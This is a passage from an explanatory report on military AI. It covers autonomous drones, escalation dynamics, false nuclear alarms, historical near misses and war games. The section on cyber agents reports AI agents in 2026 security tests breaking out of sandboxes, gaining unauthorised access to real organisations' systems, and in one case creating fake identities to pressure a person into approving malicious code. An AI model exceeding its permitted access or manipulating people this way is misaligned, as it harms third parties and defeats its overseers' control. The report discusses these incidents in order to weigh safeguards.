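Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous, because the operator picked the individual target. The main danger is that the situation changes when the operator can no longer react. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. If the chance of a change that makes the attack unlawful is 0.5% a minute, the figure used earlier for a loitering munition, it is less than 0.2% over those 20 seconds. The tracker can also jump to a similar vehicle that crosses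 in front of the first. This is more worrying on a road that civilians use than in an empty field.

Claims that drones in Ukraine also choose their own targets are harder to verify. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drones had carried out attacks without human control on a small scale, and that the software could recognise 64 types of Russian military object. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself. Both sources may have had reason to exaggerate, since Saker was selling its product and the agency was describing an enemy's weapon. Both claims are plausible, because a cheap onboard computer can run an image classifier, but neither came with evidence that outsiders could use to confirm a particular attack.

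### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim that an autonomous weapon hunted people comes from a UN panel of experts. In March 2021 the panel reported on fighting in Libya a year earlier, when forces of the UN-recognised government drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. It said the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

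The panel described what the weapons were programmed to do. It did not state that a Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself in any particular attack, or that one had killed anybody, but newspapers soon reported that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time. The words "remotely engaged" could equally describe a drone flown by a human pilot. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone-warfare researcher whose article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* brought the passage to public attention, pointed out several of these uncertainties.

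STM, the Turkish manufacturer, denied the interpretation in June 2021, and its chief executive said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. This does not settle the matter either, because the company's earlier advertising had emphasised autonomy, and an operator might press the button before launch rather than for each target. The panel's photographs of Kargu-2 wreckage showed that somebody had used the drone in Libya, but not in which mode.

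Even if every witness were honest, nobody could prove afterwards whether a person or a program made the final choice, because a drone that loses its link stops sending video and then destroys its own computer when it explodes. Proof would require a recorder that survives the explosion, or for armies to release footage from a second drone watching the first.

### What the record cannot separate

None of these cases has a comparison group. To learn whether Maven made wrongful strikes more or less common, a researcher would need a similar campaign planned without it, and older wars are a poor substitute. According to Crootof, experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan, so people made many such errors with less help from software. But those incidents were often attacks on suspected militants in places full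 of civilians, whereas the Iran campaign began with fixed sites from a list.

A comparison would also have to count total harm, because more strikes can cause more harm overall even if the rate of mistakes falls. Albergotti expects automation to be more precise than people, but also to allow "deadly errors at scale".

The cases that reach the public are also a biased sample. Journalists and investigators studied Minab closely because so many children died there. The public would probably never learn of an equally outdated entry that sent a missile into an empty warehouse, or of a school that software had removed from a target list. Militaries hold the records of both. Minab therefore shows that Maven's users could miss an old record, but not how often they did.

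Any one of several changes might have saved the school: updating the database, connecting the analyst's note to it, looking at a recent image, keeping the civilian-harm staff or adding Palantir's later check. When several changes could each have prevented a death, it makes little sense to divide the blame by percentage between people and AI. It is more useful to ask which change would prevent the most deaths for the least effort, and the answer may differ between wars. In Gaza, stricter limits on civilian deaths would probably have saved more people than a more accurate Lavender, because so many of the dead were bystanders.

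Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the results of a strike matters most. An army that did so could compare its error rates with and without the software, even if it kept the numbers secret. The team best placed to do this work at Central Command had one member when the war began.

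## How could military AI widen a war that nobody wanted?

The mistakes in Gaza and Iran happened in wars that governments had already chosen to fight. Critics of military AI also fear that it could turn a crisis between nuclear-armed states into a war, or a limited war into a nuclear one, even if neither government wanted it. No such war has happened, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) reports almost no evidence yet on how AI affects nuclear risk. Both sides therefore rely on chains of cause and effect, any of which someone might be able to interrupt.

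### Machines that react to each other

Two navies might keep swarms of armed drones near a disputed island and let the software counter-attack by itself, because a swarm that waits for a human order may lose most of its drones before the order arrives. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how this could go wrong. One swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires. The other detects real shots and fires back. If each response takes half a second and the officers need ten seconds to understand the first report, the swarms exchange 20 volleys before anyone can intervene.

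Two programs can escalate against each other even if neither is faulty. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other. One set its price just below its rival's, and the other set its own about 27% above. Each rule made some sense alone, but together they raised the price roughly tenfold every ten rounds.

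The best-known analogy is the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to CNNMoney (2010), European debt had already unsettled the market that day when a large investor used a program to sell futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of share prices. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program had 75,000 contracts to sell and sold them at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other traders' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold even faster. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before recovering about two-thirds of the loss.

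*The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. This is the most worrying part of the analogy, because testing each program separately might not have revealed the danger. Rival navies are even less likely to find such a problem, since they cannot test their swarms against each other.

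The analogy is weaker on how the crash ended. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes how the exchange automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which prices stabilised. All the traders had to obey the exchange, but no authority can pause two navies, a point Scharre made in Foreign Policy (2018) when he warned of a "flash war". A naval clash can also do permanent damage, such as sinking a ship, while share prices can recover within minutes.

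However, war is slower than trading because weapons have to travel. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a missile exchange would still take hours, and even a lightning invasion would take days. He thought it might be 30 or 40 years before large-scale fighting outpaced human control, which some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity". Software has improved quickly enough to make that forecast doubtful, but better software does not make missiles fly much faster. Two swarms could destroy each other before an officer understood what was happening, but both governments would usually still have time to decide whether to continue.

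Speed can put pressure on those decisions even if machines don't react to each other. In NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz notes that fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory. A government that expects to lose its headquarters within hours might authorise local commanders to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz examined these dangers earlier, in his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*.

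Each navy can limit the danger without the other's agreement. Defense One (2015) describes a person in the loop as a "human circuit breaker", and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests automatic circuit breakers modelled on those in stock markets. A navy could program its swarm to fire only at drones that have fired, to stop after a set number of shots, and never to attack a crewed ship without a person's approval. The navy would probably lose more drones in a real attack, but those losses are worth accepting to prevent a sensor error from killing a rival's sailors.

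### A malfunction that looks like an attack

Suppose a patrol drone's software mistakes a coastguard boat for an enemy vessel and sinks it. The government that owns the drone gave no such order, but the other government sees only the wreck and the dead crew, and bombs the drone's base. The first government, which may not have found the fault yet, takes the bombing for an unprovoked attack. In *AI and International Security*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas warns that malfunctions can quickly lead to miscalculation and escalation between states.

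Shared software could make an accidental attack harder to recognise as an accident. When a nervous pilot fires by mistake, the shot is usually isolated, which is a sign that nobody planned it. If 40 drones have the same fault and the same weather triggers it, they may attack 40 boats within a minute. The other government could reasonably think that a war had begun.

The drone's owner has to convince the other government that the attack was a mistake before it retaliates. A hotline would help them talk sooner, but blaming the software would not be convincing on its own, because a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same thing. Grounding every drone of that type would be more convincing, because a deliberate attacker would not want to give up its weapons. Handing over the drone's recorded sensor data would also be more convincing. Altmann and Sauer propose tamper-resistant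 recorders for checking compliance with a treaty, and the same records could help show that an attack was a mistake. But militaries would be reluctant to share them, and Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that secrecy about military AI encourages rivals to assume the worst.

Truthfully explaining that an AI made a deadly mistake may not calm anyone, because the security experts in Lin-Greenberg's research were more willing to retaliate for such a mistake than for one made by a person. His war games suggest that escalation is less likely when the malfunction destroys only a drone.

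### Restraint that nobody notices

In a crisis, governments learn about each other partly from what their forces choose not to do. A captain who could lawfully fire on an intruder but only follows it shows that his government would prefer to avoid a fight. Scharre says a military can give people ambiguous orders, such as to defend themselves without starting a war, and trust them to work out what that means. He is not sure AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way.

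A machine can fail to show restraint. If it is ordered to fire on any ship that comes within five kilometres, it may fire on one drifting with a dead engine, which a captain would have recognised as harmless. It can also fail to report restraint by the other side. Software that counts threatening acts might report to a president that 12 aircraft approached the border, but leave out that they all turned back at the usual distance. The president would then mistake the opponent's caution for a growing threat.

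This problem may shrink as AI improves. Language models now handle vague instructions well, and Scharre agreed with an interviewer that they might judge a crisis sensibly, but asked how reliably they would do so. Their reliability would be hard to test because there have been few crises between nuclear powers, and historians still disagree about which acts of restraint kept those crises from becoming wars.

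Simple rules could sometimes make restraint easier to see. If a navy announces that its drones never fire first and keeps to that for several years, its rival may trust the rule more than the judgment of an unknown officer on a ship's bridge. But the rival could also exploit the rule by sailing up to the drones and disabling them. It is safer to keep people in command where rival forces meet at close range, and to have someone who knows the opponent's habits check the software's summaries before leaders read them.

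### When waiting becomes dangerous

Nuclear-armed states deter one another by protecting enough weapons to retaliate after an attack, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. They hide some of these weapons on submarines and move others around large territories on lorries. AI could make both easier to find. Horowitz describes software that combines images and signals from many drones and other sensors to follow mobile launchers almost in real time. Sensors on the seabed could detect submarines as they pass through narrow waters, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

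A simple calculation shows why this might tempt a government to attack. Suppose its country suffers no harm if peace holds, 100 units of harm if the enemy strikes first, and 60 if the government strikes first, because some enemy weapons survive and hit back. If the chance that the enemy is about to attack is *p*, the expected harm from waiting is 100*p*, while the harm from striking is 60 whatever the enemy had planned. Striking first therefore leads to less expected harm for the country once *p* is above 60%.

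Now AI tracking helps the government destroy more launchers, so it loses only 30 if it strikes first. Striking then has a lower expected loss than waiting whenever *p* is above 30%. At a suspicion level of 40%, for example, the government was previously better off waiting but is now better off attacking.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gives a general rule that compares the loss from wrongly attacking with the loss from wrongly waiting. In the original case, an unnecessary attack is 60 worse than peace, and failing to forestall a real attack is 40 worse than striking first. Striking first is therefore the better choice only when the probability of an enemy attack exceeds 60 / (60 + 40), or 60%. With better tracking, the two losses are 30 and 70, so the threshold falls to 30%. The same formula set the threshold for flagging a launcher, where the two mistakes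 were a false positive and a miss.

The enemy can make the same calculation, but Schelling found that the two sides' fears do not necessarily build on each other. In his example, a homeowner with a gun meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fear that the other will shoot out of fear. If both know the basic chance that the other will attack without good reason, and that chance is too low to make either of them shoot, both can see that the other has no reason to shoot in self-defence. Better tracking is dangerous in this model because a lower chance of attack is then enough to make a government strike first, even if neither government becomes more hostile.

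In practice, a disarming strike would be extremely difficult. Horowitz points out that an attacker can know where a launcher is now without knowing where it will be when the missile lands. A lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 13 kilometres during a missile's 20-minute flight. The attacker would also have to destroy nearly every launcher at once. If a country had 100 launchers and each had a 95% chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.6%. If each had a 99% chance, it would still be only 37%.

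Submarines are even harder to find. Underwater drones have little room for batteries and cannot easily send messages through water, and covering even narrow passages would take a very large number of sensors. Horowitz accepts that the risk would grow if these technologies improved faster than experts expect.

Scharre also considers a successful disarming strike very unlikely, but worries about how the potential victim will react. He thinks China's nuclear build-up is partly a response to American drones, satellites and other technology that made its weapons seem vulnerable. A frightened government might also plan to launch its missiles as soon as it receives a warning, before the enemy can destroy them. A false alarm could then start a nuclear war even if nobody could have carried out the strike the government feared.

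Governments can reduce this danger by making their weapons harder to destroy. Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, during the Cold War, that a force able to survive an attack need not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm. His book adds a less obvious remedy: a government can make its own surprise attack less likely to succeed, in a way that the enemy can see. He compares this to two distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business. By the same reasoning, a government might gain from *not* tracking its rival's submarines, although it would struggle to prove that it had stopped.

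### False alarms and planted data

A warning system might detect 99% of real attacks and give a false alarm on 0.1% of days without one, or about once every three years. The probability that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, just as the probability that a flagged person was a fighter depended on the share of fighters in the town. The last column of the table adds a second sensor that is equally good, fails for unrelated reasons and gives no alarm.

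| Chance of an attack that day, before any alarm | Chance after an alarm | Chance if the second sensor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 9% |

On a quiet day, an alarm is almost certainly false. In a severe crisis, when leaders already think there is a 1 in 100 chance of an attack, the same alarm raises that estimate to 91%, which is above both thresholds for striking first. One alarm would push a government past the 60% threshold if it had already put the chance of attack above about 1 in 660. After AI tracking lowered the threshold to 30%, a prior chance of about 1 in 2,300 would be enough. Better tracking and ordinary false alarms are therefore more dangerous together than either is alone.

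Real warning systems lack such reliable figures. Nobody has a large set of recorded nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated ones. Its false-alarm rate in peacetime may also be a poor guide to its rate in a crisis, when both sides move unusual numbers of aircraft, ships and launchers.

An enemy, or anyone else who wanted a war, could also plant false data. The political scientist James Johnson warned in 2021 that a third party might use AI to draw two nuclear powers into a conflict, a danger known as catalytic war. If hackers raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% during the crisis, an alarm would mean a 50% chance of attack. Officers who did not know about the hacking would still believe the chance was 91%.

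Bad data can also come from a government's own staff. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as the stockpiling of blood. According to Scharre, KGB officers had to produce reports to be judged successful, so they filled the system with worthless information. Modern software could analyse such reports much faster, but the reports would be no more accurate.

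Schelling found that imperfect warning systems can make two sides' fears build on each other. A government that thinks an attack is more likely may accept weaker evidence of one, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has a reason to accept weaker evidence too. As an illustration, if each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 1% plus half of the other's, both chances settle at 2%. If it is 1% plus nine-tenths of the other's, both settle at 10%.

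An independent sensor is the best protection in this example, since the chance of an attack in a crisis falls from 91% to 9% if the sensor detects nothing. A second program analysing the same satellite images would not give the same protection. Watch officers are another safeguard, and one of them correctly rejected a false alarm in 1983. Horowitz fears that a military that trusted its algorithm completely might cut the number of officers or leave them out. Scharre suggests that AI would be better used to produce reasons why an alarm might be false, such as a loaded training tape or the launch of a scientific rocket. Officers could check these reasons without having to trust the AI's estimate of the danger.

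### Systems fielded too soon

A government that expects its rival to field an autonomous weapon next year has a reason to cut its own testing short. According to Altmann and Sauer, Robert Work said in 2016 that the United States did not intend to delegate lethal authority to machines but might have to decide how to compete with a rival more willing to do so. Because both sides keep their programmes secret, each may be rushing to match a weapon that the other has not built.

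Shorter testing leaves more errors undiscovered. Testers need three million error-free observations to show that an error rate is below one in a million. If they have to stop after 750,000, they can only show that it is below four in a million. They also have less time to try unusual conditions, where distribution shift causes problems.

Horowitz divides the adoption of a new technology into three stages. At first people expect too much of it and stop looking for its mistakes. After some accidents they trust it less than they should, even as it improves. Eventually their expectations match its performance. He thinks the greatest danger comes when a military is enthusiastic enough to field a system that still has serious safety problems. Rapid progress could shorten this period by making the systems reliable sooner. Very slow progress could also be safe, because militaries would not think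 the systems were ready.

Governments that doubt their nuclear weapons would survive an attack have the most reason to risk automating them. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than the United States. Russia has pursued Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. Such a drone could make a weak country feel safer, which might calm a crisis, but nobody would be on board to notice a mistake.

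A government does not have to copy every risk its rival takes. Scharre points out that if automating nuclear launches is unwise, another country's decision to do it does not make it wise. This argument is convincing for a country whose submarines would survive an attack, since it gains little by launching a few minutes sooner. It is less convincing for drone swarms, where the slower side may lose. For swarms, the best hope is that commanders refuse weapons that don't work. Horowitz notes that the difficulty of validating AI is already one of the main obstacles to the American military adopting it.

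### Cyber agents that exceed their task

Scharre expects militaries to hand over control in cyberspace long before they do on the battlefield, because software can act there within seconds. An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out many steps by itself, could search an enemy's networks for weaknesses much faster than a team of people.

In 2026, several companies discovered that such agents can exceed their limits. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic later concluded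 that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

Meta disclosed a similar case in August (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). In September, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered other companies' systems during a test (MediaPost, 2026, *Google*). The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, and one of them created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

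Anthropic found its three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, according to TechSpot, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a military that ran a million such tasks would cause about 43 unintended intrusions. The true figure could be very different. The companies had told these models to hack and had run them without the usual safeguards, so the tests resemble military use. But many of the runs may have had no route to the internet, so the rate among agents that could reach real systems may be much higher. A military would also know that its agents were working on real networks and could tell them so.

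None of these intrusions caused an international crisis, but a future one might. Suppose an AI agent is ordered to spy on an air-defence supplier. It finds a password for another network and logs in because that network seems useful for its task. The network also carries orders to nuclear forces. The defenders detect the intruder but cannot tell whether it is there to copy files or to disable their missiles, since both begin with the same access. During a crisis, they may conclude that a first strike is coming.

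Horowitz notes that some countries mix nuclear and conventional command systems. The Chinese analysts Tong Zhao and Li Bin warned in 2017 that an opponent might damage China's nuclear forces while attacking conventional ones, and that Beijing could misread the opponent's intentions. An autonomous agent adds to this danger because its own government may not know where it has gone. When the other side complains about an intrusion, officials might deny it because they don't know it happened, and they would appear to be lying.

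The most useful safeguard is a technical barrier that the agent cannot remove. The 2026 cases show that written instructions are not enough, because the models were falsely told they had no internet access and their behaviour depended partly on that statement. A cyber command could allow access only to networks on an approved list, require a person to approve each addition, and keep a log that shows officials exactly what the agent did. The barrier would slow the agent down, and a very capable agent might find a way around it, as OpenAI's models did.

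### Do wars start by accident?

Many historians doubt that governments stumble into wars. Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that the decision to fight is deliberate, and that what leaders fail to foresee is usually the war's length and cost. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for pre-emptive wars, which a state starts mainly because it expects an immediate attack. He found only three since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. Leaders seem to need much more than an unfavourable calculation to strike first.

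Horowitz gives several reasons to expect similar caution with AI. Leaders dislike limiting their options, and they want particularly tight control over nuclear weapons. Militaries want weapons that work, which gives them reason to avoid a warning system with serious flaws. War plans already account for a rapid conventional defeat, so faster fighting would not necessarily push a government into using nuclear weapons. He also objects that many frightening scenarios assume states will act against their own obvious interests.

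AI could also make unwanted wars less likely. Better surveillance makes it harder to hide preparations for an attack, and gives officers more ways to check an alarm. Faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, and detecting it, confirming it and sending out orders takes 12, a leader has 8 minutes to decide. Software that saved 4 minutes would give the leader 12. Officers who distrusted good software might miss these benefits, for example by ignoring its correct finding that an alarm was false.

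These arguments are strong against the idea that machines will start a major war by themselves, but weaker against inadvertent escalation, because most of the chains of events described here include a deliberate human decision. A president who retaliates for a malfunction, or launches missiles after a false alarm, chooses to escalate. Blainey could count the result as a deliberate war, but a critic of AI could still say nobody would have wanted it if they had known the facts.

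The historical record is also too short to be very reassuring about nuclear war. If the risk of an unwanted nuclear war had been 1% a year since 1945, there would still have been a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without one. During those years, the people managing crises could also usually stop and check their information.

AI could give leaders more time to think, depending on how governments use the minutes it saves. If it saved 4 minutes, a president could spend them asking whether a second sensor had confirmed the attack. But the military might fear that the enemy's software had also become faster, and ask for the launch order 4 minutes earlier.

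## What do near misses and war games with people show?

People have already had to decide within minutes whether to trust a computer warning of an attack. The best-known cases, from 1979 to 1988, long predate modern AI, but in each one computers processed sensor data that people then had to interpret. Researchers have also put officers, politicians and members of the public into imaginary crises to see how uncrewed or automated weapons change their choices.

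### A test that looked like a war

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks on the United States and Canada, showed a massive Soviet strike. The data came from a test scenario that had somehow reached the live display. In *NORAD False Alarm*, a White House memo, Odom (1979) forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Brown said that officers at other command posts noticed anomalies within 60 seconds, because the satellites and radars sending them data directly had detected nothing, and that the alarm was dismissed on a conference call in less than six minutes.

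Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Brown stressed that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. But the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, later posted documents under a headline stating that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. That claim is hard to reconcile with Brown's account.

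Investigators never found the exact cause. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The alarm also caused a diplomatic quarrel. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the American reply called parts of his message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

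### The chip that inserted twos

NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft to start the engines within about two minutes. NORAD's staff said they had detected no launches, but they couldn't see what their own equipment was sending to SAC. SAC's screen cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen later showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and then 220 land-based ones that had supposedly landed.

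In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) found that all the command posts disbelieved the data within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and each command post was seeing different data. The alert still lasted 32 minutes, slightly longer than a land-based missile would have taken to arrive. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off even though officers had already concluded that the data was false.

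Three days later there was another false alarm, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. According to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a software change meant to catch the error failed, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and that he worried repeated false alarms might cause people to ignore a real one.

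One of the warnings nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, later a defense secretary, wrote that a 3 a.m. call woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with a report of about 250 missiles, and that a second call put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute from phoning Carter when a third call told him that other systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) connects the call with 3 June 1980, which better fits the hour and the 2s in the missile counts.

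Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. They were right that many steps remained, and no bomber even taxied. Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, thinks the same record shows that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". He asks why officers who already disbelieved the data called a higher-level conference instead of ending the alert, and suspects they followed their checklists over their own judgement. He also asks readers to imagine the screen showing a sophisticated AI's assessment instead of a number. A call to NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the AI had reached its assessment.

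The two alarms give some support to this worry. The twos in 1980 produced absurd numbers that officers quickly recognised as false, but the 1979 scenario was designed to resemble an attack and may have convinced NORAD for a time. A warning algorithm trained on simulated attacks could make equally plausible mistakes. In both years, the United States was protected by a separate path for raw sensor data that bypassed the faulty equipment. After June 1980, SAC told its duty officers to compare the two sources, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft.

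### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more, and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, described his reaction in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). Another group of operators told him they had registered no missiles, but his instructions were to rely on the computer. He was suspicious because the alert had passed 28 or 29 checks so easily. He phoned headquarters to report a malfunction, but he was convinced he was right only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. Thirty years later he said the odds that the alert was false had been 50-50.

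In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) write that Petrov also reasoned nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles. They think the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana had lined up so that the satellite detected sunlight reflected from high clouds over the base. Each new "launch" was probably another cloud, so the five reports came from one error and did not confirm one another. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the bases from a different angle, so that at least one satellite would always have a view free of reflections.

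The popular claim that Petrov saved the world is doubtful, although the BBC considers it almost certain that the Soviet Union would have retaliated if he had reported an attack. The alarm probably went up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more headquarters would have assessed it. Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Petrov's judgement still mattered, because nobody knows how his superiors would have reacted if he had told them the attack was real. His reasoning about five missiles would not have helped if the clouds had produced 500 false reports.

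### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The crew misread correct data from the ship's Aegis system and reported the airliner as a diving fighter. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) explains how they made this mistake.

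The first mistake involved a separate device for reading aircraft codes. An operator selected the airliner as it took off but left the device reading signals from around the airport for almost 90 seconds. It picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced that the airliner was an F-14 fighter. Another sailor later called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. The ship's main air-defence adviser passed the sailor's report to the captain without checking the display in front of him.

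The captain had known about the aircraft for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and had spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. All 290 people on the airliner died. The inquiry concluded that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Among his superiors, General George Crist thought the false report might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings.

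Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, puts more of the blame on the system. In this account, the captain asked about the aircraft by a track number that the computer had since reassigned to an American jet that was descending, so he received a correct answer about the wrong aircraft. The ship's large screens also couldn't show altitude in real time, a flaw that Crowe wanted engineers to look at. Cox adds that the captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner but didn't tell the *Vincennes*, because he assumed that its more advanced radar gave it a better picture.

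The Pentagon then publicly repeated the crew's version. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first said the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. The inquiry found that one sailor's figure of 7,800 feet was the altitude of the wreckage as it fell. According to Cox, Iranians still believe the attack was deliberate. But the attack did not lead to a wider war, and Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later.

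### The cases nobody can count

Near misses show how people handle false data, but not how often a false alarm would lead to nuclear war. The known cases all ended without the use of nuclear weapons, since a nuclear war might have left few historians to study the false alarm that started it.

Counts of alarms differ by source. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, and that NORAD had "no" confidence in the warning each time. Hart and Goldwater used a much broader count, reporting that officers held 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, and four at the next level up. Officers had never held the highest-level conference, which would bring in the president.

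Four serious alarms without a war are weak evidence of safety. If each had carried a 20% chance of ending in war, there would still have been a 41% chance that none did. In one, on 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar reported with high confidence that a missile would land off Oregon. It had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), the memo that describes this alarm, was declassified only in 2013, and much less is public about Soviet alarms.

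Famous cases can also make the danger look greater than it was, because people remember the alarms that went furthest and forget those that officers dismissed in a routine call. But the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 came when neither side was in an acute crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that they could have ended worse during a serious confrontation, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. The crew of the *Vincennes*, who were already in a battle and had been warned of an attack, did not catch their mistake. One case can't establish that combat was the reason, but it fits the earlier calculation, in which the same alarm is far more convincing during a crisis.

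### Losing a drone, losing a crew

In a war game, researchers can choose the crisis and repeat it. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, ran one at RAND, a US research institute. The game was set in a future East Asian conflict that pitted the United States and its allies against China, with autonomous weapons in common use. The speed of these weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons. The game suggested that crewed forces might deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones.

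The game had no comparison group, so it could not show that the same players would have escalated less with ordinary weapons. It is mainly useful for revealing behaviour that planners might overlook, such as using a weapon's autonomy as a signal. Wong and colleagues recommended gaming more scenarios.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a war game with comparison groups. In early 2023, people with at least ten years of national security experience played a crisis with a rival great power, and the organisers randomly varied what they knew about the rival's AI. This made no observable difference to the players' strategies. A small experiment can miss a moderate effect, though, and being told about a rival's AI is different from facing weapons that react within seconds.

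The effect was much clearer in Lin-Greenberg's games, where only the teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended strikes. The games ran at the same time with nearly identical scenarios, Lin-Greenberg wrote in War on the Rocks, so differences in the crisis cannot easily explain the result. Lin-Greenberg also reported that a separate survey experiment supported it.

The games are good evidence that losing a crew makes retaliation more likely, but they give only a rough idea of how much. Even if each of the four teams that lost a drone had a 40% chance of recommending strikes, there would be a 13% chance that none of them did. The number of teams matters more than the number of players, because members of a team influence one another. Larger games are possible. Lamparth and colleagues recruited more than 200 experts for theirs, mainly to compare them with language models.

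On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the lack of a crew kept the incident from starting a broader war. President Trump approved strikes but called them off, saying that the expected deaths, about 150, would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. That supports Lin-Greenberg, but the decision was close, and a president given a lower estimate might have gone ahead.

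An Iranian commander said his forces could have hit a crewed American aircraft flying nearby but chose the drone instead. If governments expect a mild response to the loss of a drone, they may shoot at drones more often.

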